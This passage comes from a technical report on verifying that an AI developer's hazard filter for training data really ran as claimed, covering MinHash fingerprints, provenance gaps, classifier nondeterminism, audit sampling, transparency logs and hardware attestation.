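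Datasig serves a different purpose. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* describes a prototype that condenses a dataset into 400 hash values, which anyone can compare with another dataset's values without seeing the data. It uses a technique called MinHash. For datasets A and B, the overlap is:

J = (items in both A and B) ÷ (items in A or B)

MinHash scrambles the items in each set in 400 different ways and keeps the smallest result each time. The chance that A and B have the same result for any one scramble is J, so the fraction of results that match estimates J. The typical error is at most about 1/√400, or 5 percentage points. When Trail of Bits compared MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with half of itself, the fingerprints gave an overlap of 52.5% instead of 50%.

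A fingerprint like this could help an auditor estimate how much of the raw corpus survived filtering, even if the developer had rearranged the documents into different shards. It can't show that two datasets are identical. If they differ slightly, with a J of 0.999, the chance that all 400 values match is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. Swapping a few hundred hazardous documents into a corpus of billions would almost certainly leave the fingerprint unchanged.

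None of these formats can show whether the filter was good enough. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating provenance or a bill of materials as automatic proof that a system meets a requirement. Even a perfect record of a run with a threshold of 0.80 is not evidence that the threshold was sensible.

### Common gaps in honest records

Incomplete records are common even when nobody intends to deceive. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, studied 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that repeats a processing step only when one of its listed inputs changes. They replayed 38,083 commits and automatically analyzed the code to find inputs that developers had forgotten to list. Of 3,969 steps that ran a Python program, 54% omitted at least one of the project's own code files from their listed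 inputs, and 6% omitted the program itself.

Most omissions caused no trouble because the forgotten file rarely changed on its own. But in 3.3% of commits, affecting 31% of the projects at least once, DVC's rule would have reused an old result after its code or settings had changed. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand, confirmed a missing dependency in 36, and judged that the change had plausibly altered the output in 14. In one of these, someone had switched a text-cleaning step back on in an unlisted file. The researchers managed to rerun a few cases. In a project for predicting which customers would leave, a developer had added 13 features to an unlisted settings file, and a fresh run produced a different training table.

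These rates may not apply to large AI developers, since public projects on GitHub are a poor sample of industrial pipelines. The filter's record also avoids part of the problem by naming a commit, which covers every file in the repository but nothing the filter reads from elsewhere. Stricter checking can't make up for that gap. In a separate test, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's strictest release check stopped eight of nine simulated manipulations. It missed a change to an undeclared input because the evidence was valid for every declared input.

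Listing inputs automatically helps more. When the researchers expanded each program's list of inputs to include every local file it imports, stale results fell from 3.3% to 0.4% of commits, while the share of steps that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Similarly, a filter's developer could have the cluster generate the list of inputs instead of asking an engineer to write it.

Five other gaps are particularly likely in a data pipeline. The first concerns storage buckets, the folders in which cloud services keep files. If an engineer overwrites a shard with a corrected version, the recorded location will hold different data. The auditor can detect the replacement from the digest in the record, but can no longer rerun the filter because the original input is gone. The developer should store each snapshot under a name that includes its digest and block changes to it for as long as an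 audit is possible.

Settings that the filter fetches while running can be missing from the record. If the filter gets its threshold from an internal service at startup, someone could change the value to 0.95 for one run and then change it back, leaving the code and launch command exactly as the auditor approved them. SLSA's rule, as SignPath quotes it, forbids a platform from opening services that allow remote influence unless the provenance captures every interaction as an external parameter. The simplest way to comply is to supply all settings at launch and give the job network access only to the storage that holds its named inputs.

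Settings can also change before they reach the cluster. Many teams keep a template in the repository, and a script on an engineer's computer fills it in and submits the result. The auditor can check the template but not what the script did to it. SLSA recommends that the platform read the configuration directly from version control. Otherwise the developer has to treat the script's work as a separate build with its own provenance, which is difficult to secure on an ordinary workstation.

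Manual removals cause problems even when they are well justified. If a publisher asks the developer to delete its articles and an engineer removes them from the filtered shards by hand, the affected shards will no longer match the output manifest, and verification will fail. If the engineer then makes a new manifest, the digests will match again, but the record of the filter run will describe shards that no longer exist. The deletion should be recorded as a separate step, with the old manifest and the list of deleted documents as inputs and a new manifest as output. The list can stay private, since only its digest has to be recorded.

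With deduplication, an output shard no longer depends on only one input shard. A filter can process each document separately, but a program that removes repeated documents from the whole corpus has to compare every shard with all the others. Suppose shards 12 and 7,304 contain the same article and the program keeps the copy in shard 12. If an auditor reruns the program on shard 7,304 alone, it will keep the article and produce a different digest, even though the developer did nothing wrong.

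The developer can make this easier to check by splitting deduplication into two recorded steps. The first reads the whole corpus and writes a list of the documents to delete. The second applies the list to each shard separately, so an auditor can repeat it on a few shards with little compute. Checking the list still means processing all 10,000 shards again. Even then the lists may differ, because which copy of an article survives can depend on which machine finished first.

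## Making the filter's output reproducible

If a hazard filter passed Debian's test of reproducibility, anyone with the input shards could rerun it and compare digests. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend checking the deterministic steps of an AI pipeline this way and relying on attestations about the process only for training. They count preprocessing as deterministic, which is right for a filter made of simple rules, but a filter with a neural classifier needs careful design to produce the same output on every run.

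### Rebuilding the program and rerunning it

An auditor can rebuild the filter program from source to show that it came from the approved commit, and rerun it on the same input to show that it produced the shards. The rerun does not require the rebuild, because the auditor can fetch the container whose digest is in the filter's record. Many auditors will have to rely on the rerun alone because of the gaps in Python packaging.

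Auditors can reproduce the filter's output only if someone has kept the container it ran in. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes for NeMo Curator 26.09*, the company has stopped publishing new containers for NeMo Curator, its toolkit for preparing training data, though existing ones remain available for now. A developer who uses a newer version therefore has to build a container and archive it for as long as an audit is possible. The container doesn't include the GPU or its driver, and a driver update can change numerical results, so the filter's record should list both.

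### Blocklists and other simple rules

A blocklist search should give the same result every time, because it looks for fixed strings and counts matches in whole numbers. The surrounding software can still introduce differences. A newer text library may convert some characters to lower case differently. Python also lists a set of strings in a different order from run to run, so a filter that writes out matched terms in that order will produce different bytes. The developer can prevent both problems by pinning the library versions and sorting the output.

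The output files also depend on how a program divides its work. Hugging Face's *DataTrove*, a free library for processing training text, splits a job into tasks. With N tasks, task i reads files i, i + N, i + 2N, ... and usually writes its results to a file named after the task. With 10,000 tasks, each input shard in the running example becomes one output shard. With 1,000 tasks, each output file would combine ten input shards, so no digest would match even though the filter had kept the same documents. The number of tasks, unlike the number of workers, therefore belongs among the external parameters in the filter's record.

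Restarting a job can leave stale shards in the output. DataTrove marks each finished task with an empty file, which doesn't record the task's settings, and skips that task when an engineer relaunches the job with the same log folder. Shards made with a wrong threshold would therefore remain after the engineer corrected it. Hugging Face warns users not to reuse a log folder for a different job. NeMo Curator had a related bug, in which partial reruns sent tasks to an earlier completed attempt, until NVIDIA fixed it in version 26.09.

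### Why a classifier's score can change

Computers store most non-whole numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

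A neural classifier does billions of such additions. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that their order usually varies because GPU programs, called kernels, split up sums differently for different batch sizes to keep all the cores busy. Engineers often assume that the order varies because the cores finish at unpredictable times, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits each time. The result for a given row did change when the GPU processed it alone instead of in a batch of 2,048 rows.

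A document could therefore score 0.7998 in one batch and 0.8001 in another, so the hazard filter would keep it the first time and remove it the second.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often changing only the batch size flips the verdicts of small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, 0.14% of verdicts flipped. In fp16, another 16-bit format that keeps more digits, 0.018% flipped. In the 32-bit format fp32, none flipped in 201,960 evaluations. The tasks, identifying spam and the sentiment of film reviews, were fairly easy, and the batches were small. Khatri expects safety classifiers to be more sensitive because more of their cases lie close to the decision boundary.

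Even these low rates would defeat a comparison of digests. Suppose each shard in the running example contains 200,000 documents and the blocklist sends 8% of them, or 16,000, to the classifier:

bf16: 16,000 × 0.0014 ≈ 22 changed decisions per shard

fp16: 16,000 × 0.00018 ≈ 3 changed decisions per shard

In bf16, practically every shard would have a new digest. In fp16, about 94% of shards would if the flips were spread at random. Even fp32 may not be safe, since zero flips in 201,960 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 67,000, which could still change the digest of roughly one shard in four.

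A filter that asks a language model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict would be much less reproducible. In Khatri's bf16 tests, changing the batch size caused 25% of the generated texts to diverge by the 20th token. Across all the configurations tested, verdicts that relied on diverging text flipped 12.9% of the time at that point. Taking a score directly from the document is safer.

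### What repeatable scores cost

The easiest remedy is to use the same batches every time. A chatbot's operator can't easily do this, because each batch depends on who else is using the service, but a filter reads a fixed set of files. Its developer can put the documents in a fixed order, split them into batches of, say, 64, and pad them to fixed lengths. The developer should avoid serving engines that form batches from whatever documents are waiting, as such engines normally do.

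Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, tested a version of this idea for language models that serve many users. They gave each request a fixed-width row in a fixed-size batch. The protected outputs stayed bit-for-bit identical when the other requests changed, and processing took only 0.5–0.8% longer than with ordinary batching. The guarantee holds for one combination of hardware, software and batch size, so an auditor would need the same kind of GPU. Fixed batches are not always enough. On an H100 GPU, a default attention routine could produce different text from the same prompt even with a batch size of one, so Qi and colleagues had to switch it off.

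An auditor may not need to recreate a whole batch to check one document. *CoRun* (2026) distinguishes batch invariance from a weaker property, position invariance. With a position-invariant kernel, a document's result doesn't depend on its place in the batch or on the other documents, as long as the batch shape stays the same. To check one document from a batch of 64, the auditor could then fill the other 63 places with blank text.

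Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order, so their results don't depend on batch size. They have slowed text generation in language models. In Thinking Machines Lab's first test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 to 55. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a 34.35% slowdown for SGLang, a widely used serving engine. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput when one request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels.

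The overhead has since fallen. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that serving engines switch between them depending on the batch. The engines' deterministic modes avoid this by using one conservative kernel for each operation, which made them 1.67 to 10.3 times slower per generated token in tests on two large models. Detent keeps the fast kernels but fixes the choice between them in advance, and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. A hazard classifier reads each document once and generates no text, so it avoids some of the operations hardest to make invariant. Its overhead would probably be lower than the deterministic modes' figures suggest.

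The developer could also run the classifier in fp32. That takes twice as much memory as a 16-bit format, and Khatri had to move the 8-billion-parameter models to a larger GPU to do it. Another option is to change how the classifier is trained. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds a training penalty whenever a model's two leading options are too close together. A similar penalty could leave fewer documents near the filter's threshold, though some would remain.

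### Same text, different bytes

Two files can contain the same documents and still have different digests. DataTrove compresses its output with gzip by default. A gzip file can include a timestamp and a file name, and different compression libraries may compress the same text into different bytes. NeMo Curator can write Parquet, a common table format. Since version 26.09, its Parquet files have kept descriptive metadata that earlier versions could drop, so upgrading could change every digest even if the text stays the same.

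The remedy is canonical serialisation, which prescribes exactly one way to write a document as bytes. The developer fixes the order of the fields, the character encoding and the line endings, and computes the digest before compression. Verifiers must then decompress each shard before hashing it, and the manifest needs a second list of digests if the developer also wants to identify the compressed files. Fixing the format in advance is safer than Dietrich and White's approach to Python packages, which required them to decide afterwards which differences were harmless.

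Classifier scores should go in a separate file from the text. The pipeline in NVIDIA's *Building Nemotron-CC, A High-Quality Trillion Token Dataset for LLM Pretraining* stores them beside the text as extra columns. With that arrangement, a difference in a score's last digit changes the shard's digest even if the filter makes the same decision about every document.

### Steps that depend on the whole corpus

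Nemotron-CC sets its quality thresholds by percentile, so adding text to one shard can change which documents the filter keeps from another. A fixed score threshold, such as 0.80, avoids this. A developer who needs percentiles can calculate the threshold in a separate recorded step, then treat it as a constant.

Deduplication makes the effect of a borderline filter decision harder to contain, because a decision in one shard can change the contents of another. NeMo Curator's fuzzy deduplication looks for near-copies. According to NVIDIA, it links documents that fall into the same bucket of similar texts, then groups all documents connected by a chain of links. Suppose article B resembles both A and C, which do not resemble each other. The program puts all three in one group and keeps one. But if a rounding error makes the hazard filter remove B beforehand, A and C are no longer connected and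 both stay, even if they are in different shards from B. Running deduplication before the filter prevents this particular problem.

Rerunning deduplication also requires the same random seed and the same document identifiers. NVIDIA's *Adding Document IDs*, written for an earlier version of the toolkit, describes identifiers built from a unique code for each task. These codes would normally differ between runs, so a saved list of documents to delete would be useless in a rerun. Since version 26.07, task identifiers have been deterministic for most kinds of processing step, but ambiguous cases still get a random prefix. Developers can instead use the toolkit's ID generator and save its state to a file, as NVIDIA's *Deduplication* recommends for large jobs. They also have to watch for changed defaults, such as version 26.09's switch to 16-bit arithmetic for the comparison step in meaning-based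 deduplication.

*Dolma*, a toolkit from the Allen Institute for AI, removes duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of the text seen so far. It keeps the first copy it encounters, so when several processors run at once, the copy it keeps can depend on timing. The filter also occasionally misidentifies new text as a duplicate, and these errors depend on which text was processed earlier. Using one processor and a fixed file order would make the step repeatable, but would give up the toolkit's advertised parallel processing.

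In the next link of the running example, the global shuffle spreads the documents in the 10,000 filtered shards across 2,000 training shards. There are roughly 2 billion documents, so each training shard receives about a million, around 100 from every filtered shard. An auditor can't rebuild a training shard without knowing which documents belong in it, so the developer should record the random seed, the exact shuffling program and an index of where each document came from. At 8 bytes per document, the index would take up 16 GB. The developer should also store the filtered shards so that a program can read one document without decompressing everything before it. Otherwise the auditor may have to read most of the 9.6 TB of filtered text to rebuild one 4.8 GB training shard.

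### Comparing decisions instead of bytes

If the developer can't make the scores identical, it can log them. For each document that reaches the classifier, the log would contain the digest, the score and whether the filter removed the document. At 40 bytes for each of 160 million documents, the log would take up 6.4 GB, less than 0.1% of the size of the filtered data. Someone with a copy of the same web text could use the log to find the hazardous documents, so the developer should keep it private and put only its digest in the filter's record.

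An auditor with access to the log could check a shard as follows:

1. Run the blocklist on the input shard and confirm that the log lists exactly the documents that match.
2. Score those documents and confirm that each score is within a small tolerance of the logged one.
3. Confirm that the log marks every document with a logged score of 0.80 or more as removed, and no others.
4. Remove those documents from the input shard, write the rest in canonical form, and compare the digest with the manifest.

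Only step 2 allows any difference. The other steps don't need a GPU, so the auditor could run them on all 10,000 shards. An outside rebuilder who follows the logged decisions will also get the same digests as the developer, which in-toto requires when several parties sign for the same step.

Accepting nearly identical output without such a log would be much riskier. If the auditor accepts any shard in which 99.9% of the documents match the rerun, up to 2 million documents across the corpus could differ, and a dishonest developer could use that allowance to keep the most dangerous documents.

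A tolerance on scores limits the damage a dishonest developer can do. If logged scores may differ from the auditor's by at most 0.01, any document kept in the corpus must score less than 0.81 in the rerun. The developer could at most raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81. A kept document that scored 0.99 in the rerun would fail the check, even if it were the only one.

Some evidence suggests that a narrow tolerance is realistic. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) tested a simple linear classifier with its additions in every possible order. The order changed the verdict only for inputs within a certain, very small distance of the boundary. Larger models vary more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the probability of a language model's top choice typically varied between system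 configurations by about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in bf16 and less than 0.1 in fp16. If a hazard classifier behaved similarly, a tolerance of 0.01 would cause false alarms in bf16 but leave plenty of room in fp16.

The auditor should measure the variation directly instead of relying on these figures. To do this, the auditor should score a large sample of documents with every batch size and GPU type that the agreed rules allow, then set the tolerance before seeing the developer's log. A small test could miss rare changes. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found no changed predictions in 10,000 trials, but the hazard filter makes 160 million classifier decisions.

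The direction of the disagreements also helps show whether rounding caused them. Khatri found that flips went both ways about equally often; one set of tests had 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. If the developer's log lists far more borderline documents as kept than the rerun does, rounding is an unlikely explanation. The auditor should leave some margin before drawing that conclusion, because rounding errors can be correlated.

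### How many shards to rerun

Scoring every document again would cost about as much as the original classifier run. The auditor can instead rerun a random sample of shards, chosen after the developer has committed to the full set by publishing its Merkle root. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 filtered shards did not come from the filter. Each random draw has a 99% chance of picking a genuine shard, so the chance that 300 draws include at least one false shard is:

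1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The exact figure is slightly higher because the auditor never picks the same shard twice. Rerunning 300 shards takes 3% of the original compute. The sample is much less useful when fewer shards are false:

| False shards among 10,000 | Chance that 300 reruns include one | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

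The calculation assumes that an auditor can tell a false shard from a genuine one by rerunning the filter. If the auditor compares only digests and 94% of genuine shards fail to match because of rounding, a mismatch is very weak evidence that a shard is false. Before the sample can provide useful evidence, the auditor has to decide how large a rounding difference to accept.

Sampling works best against mistakes that affect the whole run. If an engineer left the threshold at 0.95, rerunning almost any shard would reveal it. Sampling is least effective when a developer puts all the unfiltered text in a single false shard, which could hold 200,000 hazardous documents and which 300 reruns would miss 97% of the time. The exact checks on every shard would make this harder to hide, since the developer would also have to falsify the scores in the log. To catch false scores, the auditor could sample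 individual documents from across the corpus instead of whole shards. If 200,000 of the 160 million logged scores were false, a random sample of 2,400 documents would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

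## Who signs the records, and why an auditor should believe them

An auditor who reruns the hazard filter on a shard and gets the recorded digest doesn't have to trust the developer about that shard. But nobody reruns thousands of the other shards, and nobody can repeat training exactly, so for those the auditor has to rely on signed records, which are only as trustworthy as whoever controls the signing key.

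Even SLSA's Build level 3 protects records only from the people who request builds, not from those who run the platform. This works well when the two groups belong to different organisations. For example, an open-source project that builds on GitHub's machines can't make GitHub sign a false record. But an AI developer usually owns the data, the signing key and the cluster that runs the filter, so in the running example both groups work for the company under audit.

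The specification also covers dishonest producers, giving the example of SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious. If a producer's code is open source, SLSA can make malicious behaviour easier to discover by forcing it into the published code. For closed-source software, SLSA "does not provide any solutions for malicious producers". The specification leaves customers to judge whether they have another reason to trust the company, such as the legal or reputational damage it would suffer if caught. It also suggests that they could require certification by an outside auditor. Publishing the hazard filter's code would not put the developer in the open-source category, because outsiders still couldn't see the data or the run.

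### Mistakes, rogue employees and dishonest companies

Records that a company signs for itself are still useful against some problems. Suppose the filter ran with a threshold of 0.95 instead of the approved 0.80:

| How it happened | Automatic but unsigned record | Level 3 record from the developer's own cluster |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer forgot to change back a test setting | Reveals the error | Reveals the error |
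| An engineer with permission to launch runs chose 0.95 and tried to alter the record | May show a false 0.80 | Reveals the change |
| A cluster administrator chose 0.95 and signed a false record | Shows a false 0.80 | Shows a false 0.80 |
| Managers told the administrator to do it | Shows a false 0.80 | Shows a false 0.80 |

Honest mistakes are the easiest to catch because nobody is trying to hide them. An honest company can also protect itself from a rogue administrator by requiring two people to approve any use of the signing key and any login to a build machine. The first draft of SLSA called for approval, logging and auditing of all such access. Version 1.2 has no detailed rules for this, although a future track on how to run build platforms may restore them.

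A dishonest company can tell both people who approve access to let it sign a false record. The signature then helps only after other evidence has exposed the lie. If a former employee produces a log showing 0.95, the company will struggle to deny that it signed a record showing 0.80, though it might blame a stolen key. To detect the lie without a whistleblower, the auditor needs at least one piece of evidence that the company couldn't have produced alone.

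### Letting another organisation run the filter

An outside organisation can run the filter on its own machines and sign the record with its own key. AIBoMGen, which Vandendriessche and colleagues built to observe training jobs and sign bills of materials, works this way. Customers submit jobs through a web interface and can't log in to the machines, and only the platform can write to the storage that holds the results.

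Making the record took about 0.4 seconds in tests by Vandendriessche and colleagues, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. They used one computer with a consumer graphics card, so these figures are a poor guide to a large cluster, where hashing terabytes of text would take much longer. The main drawback is that customers must use approved workflows, which cover only classification and regression on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library. A hazard filter would fit this approach more easily than training does, because filter code changes less often. The operator could vet one container and let the developer supply only the data and the approved configuration.

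The developer would also have to hand over its unfiltered corpus, including the hazardous documents, and the auditor would have to trust the platform's operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. They acknowledge that someone could still falsify records by escaping from a container, exploiting a flaw in the interface or stealing the platform's key.

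AIBoMGen currently signs everything with a single key, and its developers propose letting each customer organisation control its own key in a production version. That might suit customers who want to prove their identity, but in an audit, the company being audited would control the key used to sign its own records.

The cloud company could vouch for what ran only if it operated the filter as a managed service, because a developer who rents ordinary cloud machines has administrator access to them.

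### Auditors who countersign or rerun the filter

The auditor can also provide the outside evidence. In the simplest version, the developer sends the auditor the Merkle root of the filtered shards on the day the run finishes, and the auditor signs and dates it. This takes almost no work and commits the developer to that set of shards, but it doesn't show that anyone filtered them.

Rerunning a random sample gives evidence about the filtering itself and takes a small fraction of the original compute. A sample of 300 shards contains roughly 300 GB of text, which fits on one disk. The auditor has to control the computer that does the rerun, because on the developer's cluster an administrator could return the recorded digests without running the filter. Since the input includes hazardous text, a sensible compromise might be for the auditor to bring a computer to the developer's premises and leave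 the disk there afterwards.

If the auditor then countersigns the filter's record, readers of the audit still have to trust that the auditor is competent and independent. That may be difficult if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

### Public logs and backdated records

A countersignature helps only if the auditor was already involved when the filter ran. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only record in which later changes are easy to detect, can provide similar evidence without a countersignature. The Sigstore project runs one, called Rekor, for signed records about software. According to Sigstore's *Rekor*, anyone can query the log by public key or artifact and ask for proof that it contains an entry.

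Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree that grows at one end. Each new entry changes the root, which the log's operator signs. The operator can prove that an entry is in the log, just as the developer can for a single shard. Even with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 digests. Chainguard's *An introduction to Rekor* explains that a developer can attach this proof to a file so users can check it offline. A separate consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains every entry of an older version in the same order.

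Suppose the developer logs the digest of its filter record in March. In September, tests reveal that the finished model can provide too much information about dangerous pathogens. The developer runs the filter properly and wants to pretend that the new shards date from March. If it adds the new record to the end of the log, the record's position will show that it came later. If it persuades the operator to insert the record among the March entries, the root will change, and anyone who saved a root from that period can show that someone has rewritten the log.

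The log can't prevent the developer from entering a false record in March. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out that attackers can log malicious software packages too, so an entry isn't trustworthy just because it is in the log. The benefit comes from people watching for entries that shouldn't be there. An auditor who monitors the developer's key might find two filter runs on the same corpus with different thresholds and ask which one produced the training data. The developer could avoid the question by never logging one of them, so the auditor should reject any filter record that wasn't logged before training began.

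The log's operator could also cheat by showing the auditor one version of the log and everyone else another. Sigsum (2022), a different log project, notes that users have to trust the operator and its signing key unless they can confirm that they all see the same log. Sigsum's solution is to have independent witnesses cosign the log. Sigstore's *Rekor Log Monitor* calls transparency logs "tamper-evident but not tamper-proof" and recommends hourly checks. An AI developer that ran its own log without outside witnesses would provide little protection against backdating.

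Logging takes little effort and doesn't have to reveal much. SLSA recommends publishing a digest of the attestation and a pointer to it in a third-party log. The developer could keep the filter's threshold and blocklist private, although the public would see when the developer had logged a record.

### Processors that sign the record

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, moves the signing key into the processor. It isolates a running program from the rest of the computer and signs a measurement of the code it loaded. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect an entire virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs on a physical one. They encrypt its memory so the physical computer's operating system and administrators can't read it through software.

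Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, explain how the measurement works. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes the digest of each component it loads, such as the firmware and the operating system, and adds it to a running total:

new measurement = H( old measurement ‖ component's digest )

The final measurement depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. A program inside the virtual machine can request a report that contains this measurement and up to 64 bytes that the program chooses. The processor signs the report with a key that the chip maker has certified.

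Kettle is a tool for building software in such an environment. It uses the 64 bytes to turn the processor's signature into a signature on SLSA provenance. A filter run could work the same way:

1. The auditor chooses a random number, called a nonce, and sends it with the request to run the filter.
2. The developer's cluster starts a fresh virtual machine from an approved image, and the processor measures it.
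3. Software inside the virtual machine checks the digests of the filter's code, configuration and input shards, runs the filter, and writes the provenance.
4. The software puts the provenance's SHA-256 digest in the first 32 bytes and the nonce in the rest. The processor signs the report.
5. The auditor checks the chip maker's certificate, the measurement, the nonce and the provenance's digest, then compares the filtered shards with the provenance.

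If an administrator changed "0.95" to "0.80" in the provenance, its digest would no longer match the one in the processor's report. The nonce shows that the processor signed the report after the auditor's request. If the developer also logs the report, the auditor has evidence that it existed by the date it was logged.

For step 5, the auditor needs to know which measurement to expect. Kettle's virtual machine image is reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from public source code and work out the correct value. The filter's output doesn't have to be reproducible, so hardware attestation could cover a classifier whose scores vary slightly between runs. The auditor would then have to trust the hardware instead of comparing digests.

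Kettle also has a confidential mode, in which the customer checks a report from the empty virtual machine, then sends the source code over an encrypted connection that ends inside that machine. If a filter service worked this way, the developer could use another company's machines without letting that company's staff read the corpus, which would remove one of the main objections to using an outside platform.

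The customer's code runs in the same virtual machine as the software that records it, so a malicious program might be able to interfere with its own record. Arko and Asad plan to add a sandbox around the build and cut off its network access. They describe an earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues that includes a sandbox. The risk is smaller for the hazard filter because the auditor has already reviewed its code, but the libraries it loads could cause the same problem.

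### Atlas: attestation across the pipeline

Kettle covers a single build. Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs developed Atlas to cover an AI model's whole life, from data processing to deployment. They assume that cloud companies, model hubs and the companies that make models may all cheat, for instance to get around regulations.

Atlas has four main parts:

- Measurements. A client program computes the digest of every dataset, model or other artifact that enters or leaves a pipeline.
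- Transformation attestations. Each step runs inside a TEE. The client records the operations and settings, and signs the record with a key generated there.
- Chained records. Each record contains the digests of its inputs' records. The tokeniser's record, for example, would include the digest of the filter's record, so nobody could rewrite the filter's record later without breaking the chain.
- A transparency log. It stores the records along with "golden values", the digests that verifiers should expect.

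A verification service first checks the signatures and compares the artifact with its golden value. It then checks the hardware's evidence that the step ran as expected, and finally follows the chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

The prototype uses Intel TDX and works with Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine-learning pipelines. A helper container runs beside each job and writes the records as C2PA manifests, so the pipelines didn't need major changes. The researchers also modified Rekor to check each manifest's signature and measurements before accepting it.

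Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning (further training) BERT language models and BGE reranker models, which order search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test. Reusing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. These figures are preliminary, and the researchers plan more extensive benchmarks. The tests used comparatively small models and did not include filtering a large corpus, so they don't show how much overhead Atlas would add for a 9.6 TB dataset.

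GPUs are a more serious gap. TDX protects the main processor and its memory, but large models and neural classifiers usually run on GPUs. Atlas protects data moving between the two, and the researchers expect future hardware to attest the GPU itself more fully. They leave coordination between TEEs on different training machines to future work. In the hazard filter, TDX could fully cover the blocklist search, but the classifier's scores would come from a GPU that the processor's report didn't fully cover. The auditor could check a random sample of those scores separately.

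Atlas relies on honest log operators and verifiers, but Spoczynski and colleagues expect companies that sell models to operate some of the logs. If an AI developer ran its own log, the auditor would have to trust the company being audited. Spoczynski and colleagues also argue that Atlas can reveal inputs a producer has failed to declare, but it can only do so for inputs that pass through a step it monitors.

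### Draft standards and current practice

SLSA may eventually include hardware attestation. SLSA's *Tracks*, which was still a working draft in November 2026, describes a new track for the environment in which a build runs. SLSA's *Build Environment track* sets out three levels above zero:

- Level 1 requires signed provenance for the virtual machine or container image.
- Level 2 requires the host computer's software to measure the image as it starts, which shows that the build began in the expected state.
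- Level 3 requires trusted hardware to provide the evidence, so that a compromised host can't fake it.

Levels 2 and 3 still require trust in the platform's control plane, which checks the evidence and supplies the build's inputs. On the developer's own cluster, that means trusting the developer. The draft allows platforms to let a third party check the hardware's evidence instead, and an auditor could do this. But the control plane would also have to be unable to log in to the build machine.

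The four schemes differ mainly in who signs and whom the auditor still has to trust:

| Scheme | Who or what signs | What it covers | Whom or what the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator | Training in approved workflows | The operator |
| Kettle | An Intel or AMD processor | Software builds | The chip maker and whoever has physical access |
| Atlas | A key generated inside a TEE | Data processing, training, evaluation and deployment | The chip maker, the log's operator, the verifiers, GPUs and whoever has physical access |
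| SLSA's draft level 3 | Trusted hardware and the build platform | The machine that runs a build | The chip maker, the control plane and whoever has physical access |

Vandendriessche and colleagues criticise systems like Atlas for depending on special hardware with a history of security flaws. They still consider TEEs a possible later addition to AIBoMGen, because the hardware would let customers safely run more of their own code.

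Few companies seem to use any of this. Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, write in the abstract of their 6 October talk that AI models "remain outside established provenance frameworks" such as SLSA and in-toto. They identify four gaps: fragmented records of where data and models came from, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models, and pipeline histories that someone could alter unnoticed. The claim is a little too broad, since NVIDIA already signs the models in its NGC catalogue, but Atlas and AIBoMGen are prototypes.

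Sun and Evans filled these gaps in a working pipeline by combining a data-lineage tracker called Marquez, a standard format for attesting to a computer's state, and SLSA provenance with Sigstore signatures. The pipeline can detect stages that lack verification or run in the wrong order. Their result suggests that developers could make considerable progress with existing tools, as long as they are willing to let outsiders check the evidence.

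### Weaknesses of hardware attestation

Kettle, Atlas and SLSA's draft track all exclude physical attacks. Arko and Asad's examples include inserting a device between the processor and its memory, and deliberately causing faults in the chip. They point out that an attacker would need specialised equipment and possession of the running machine. The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who rents a cloud server and worries about remote hackers. But an AI developer with its own data centre already possesses the machines and can afford the equipment. The auditor could ask for the filter to run in another company's data centre, so the developer would need that company's help to tamper with the hardware.

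Side-channel attacks don't require opening the machine, because programs that share a processor can sometimes infer each other's secrets from timing or memory use. Such an attack could reveal what is in the corpus, and one that exposed a signing key could also allow forged reports. Researchers have found flaws in TEE firmware before, and Arko and Asad expect them to find more. An auditor can reject reports from processors with outdated firmware, but this helps only after the manufacturer has fixed the flaw.

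The auditor also has to trust the chip maker, whose certificates distinguish a genuine processor from an imitation. A few companies make suitable processors, and anyone who stole a manufacturer's root key could create convincing false reports. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are an alternative, but their reports depend on Amazon's certificates, so the auditor would have to trust Amazon instead.

Even flawless hardware can only attest to what happens inside it. The developer could assemble misleading input shards beforehand, or abandon any run whose result it didn't like. It could also run the filter in a TEE, give the auditor a genuine report, and then train the model on the unfiltered text. To catch that, the auditor has to compare the digests in the report with a record of what the training job read.

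## Recording which shards the training job read

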